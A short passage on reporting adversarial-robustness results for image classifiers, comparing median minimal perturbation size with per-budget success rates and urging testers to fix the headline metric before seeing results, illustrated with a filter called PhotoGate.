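For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a single number, the average or median size of the smallest successful change. This number avoids the choice of a budget and works well for comparing deterministic classifiers. It is less useful to an operator, because two systems can have the same median of 8/255 even if a change of 1/255 succeeds on 5% of images for one and 30% for the other.

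Testers should choose the headline number before they see the results. PhotoGate's form lists success rates for altered images ranging from 7.2% to 85%, all of them correct, so someone choosing afterwards could make the same filter look fairly safe or almost useless.
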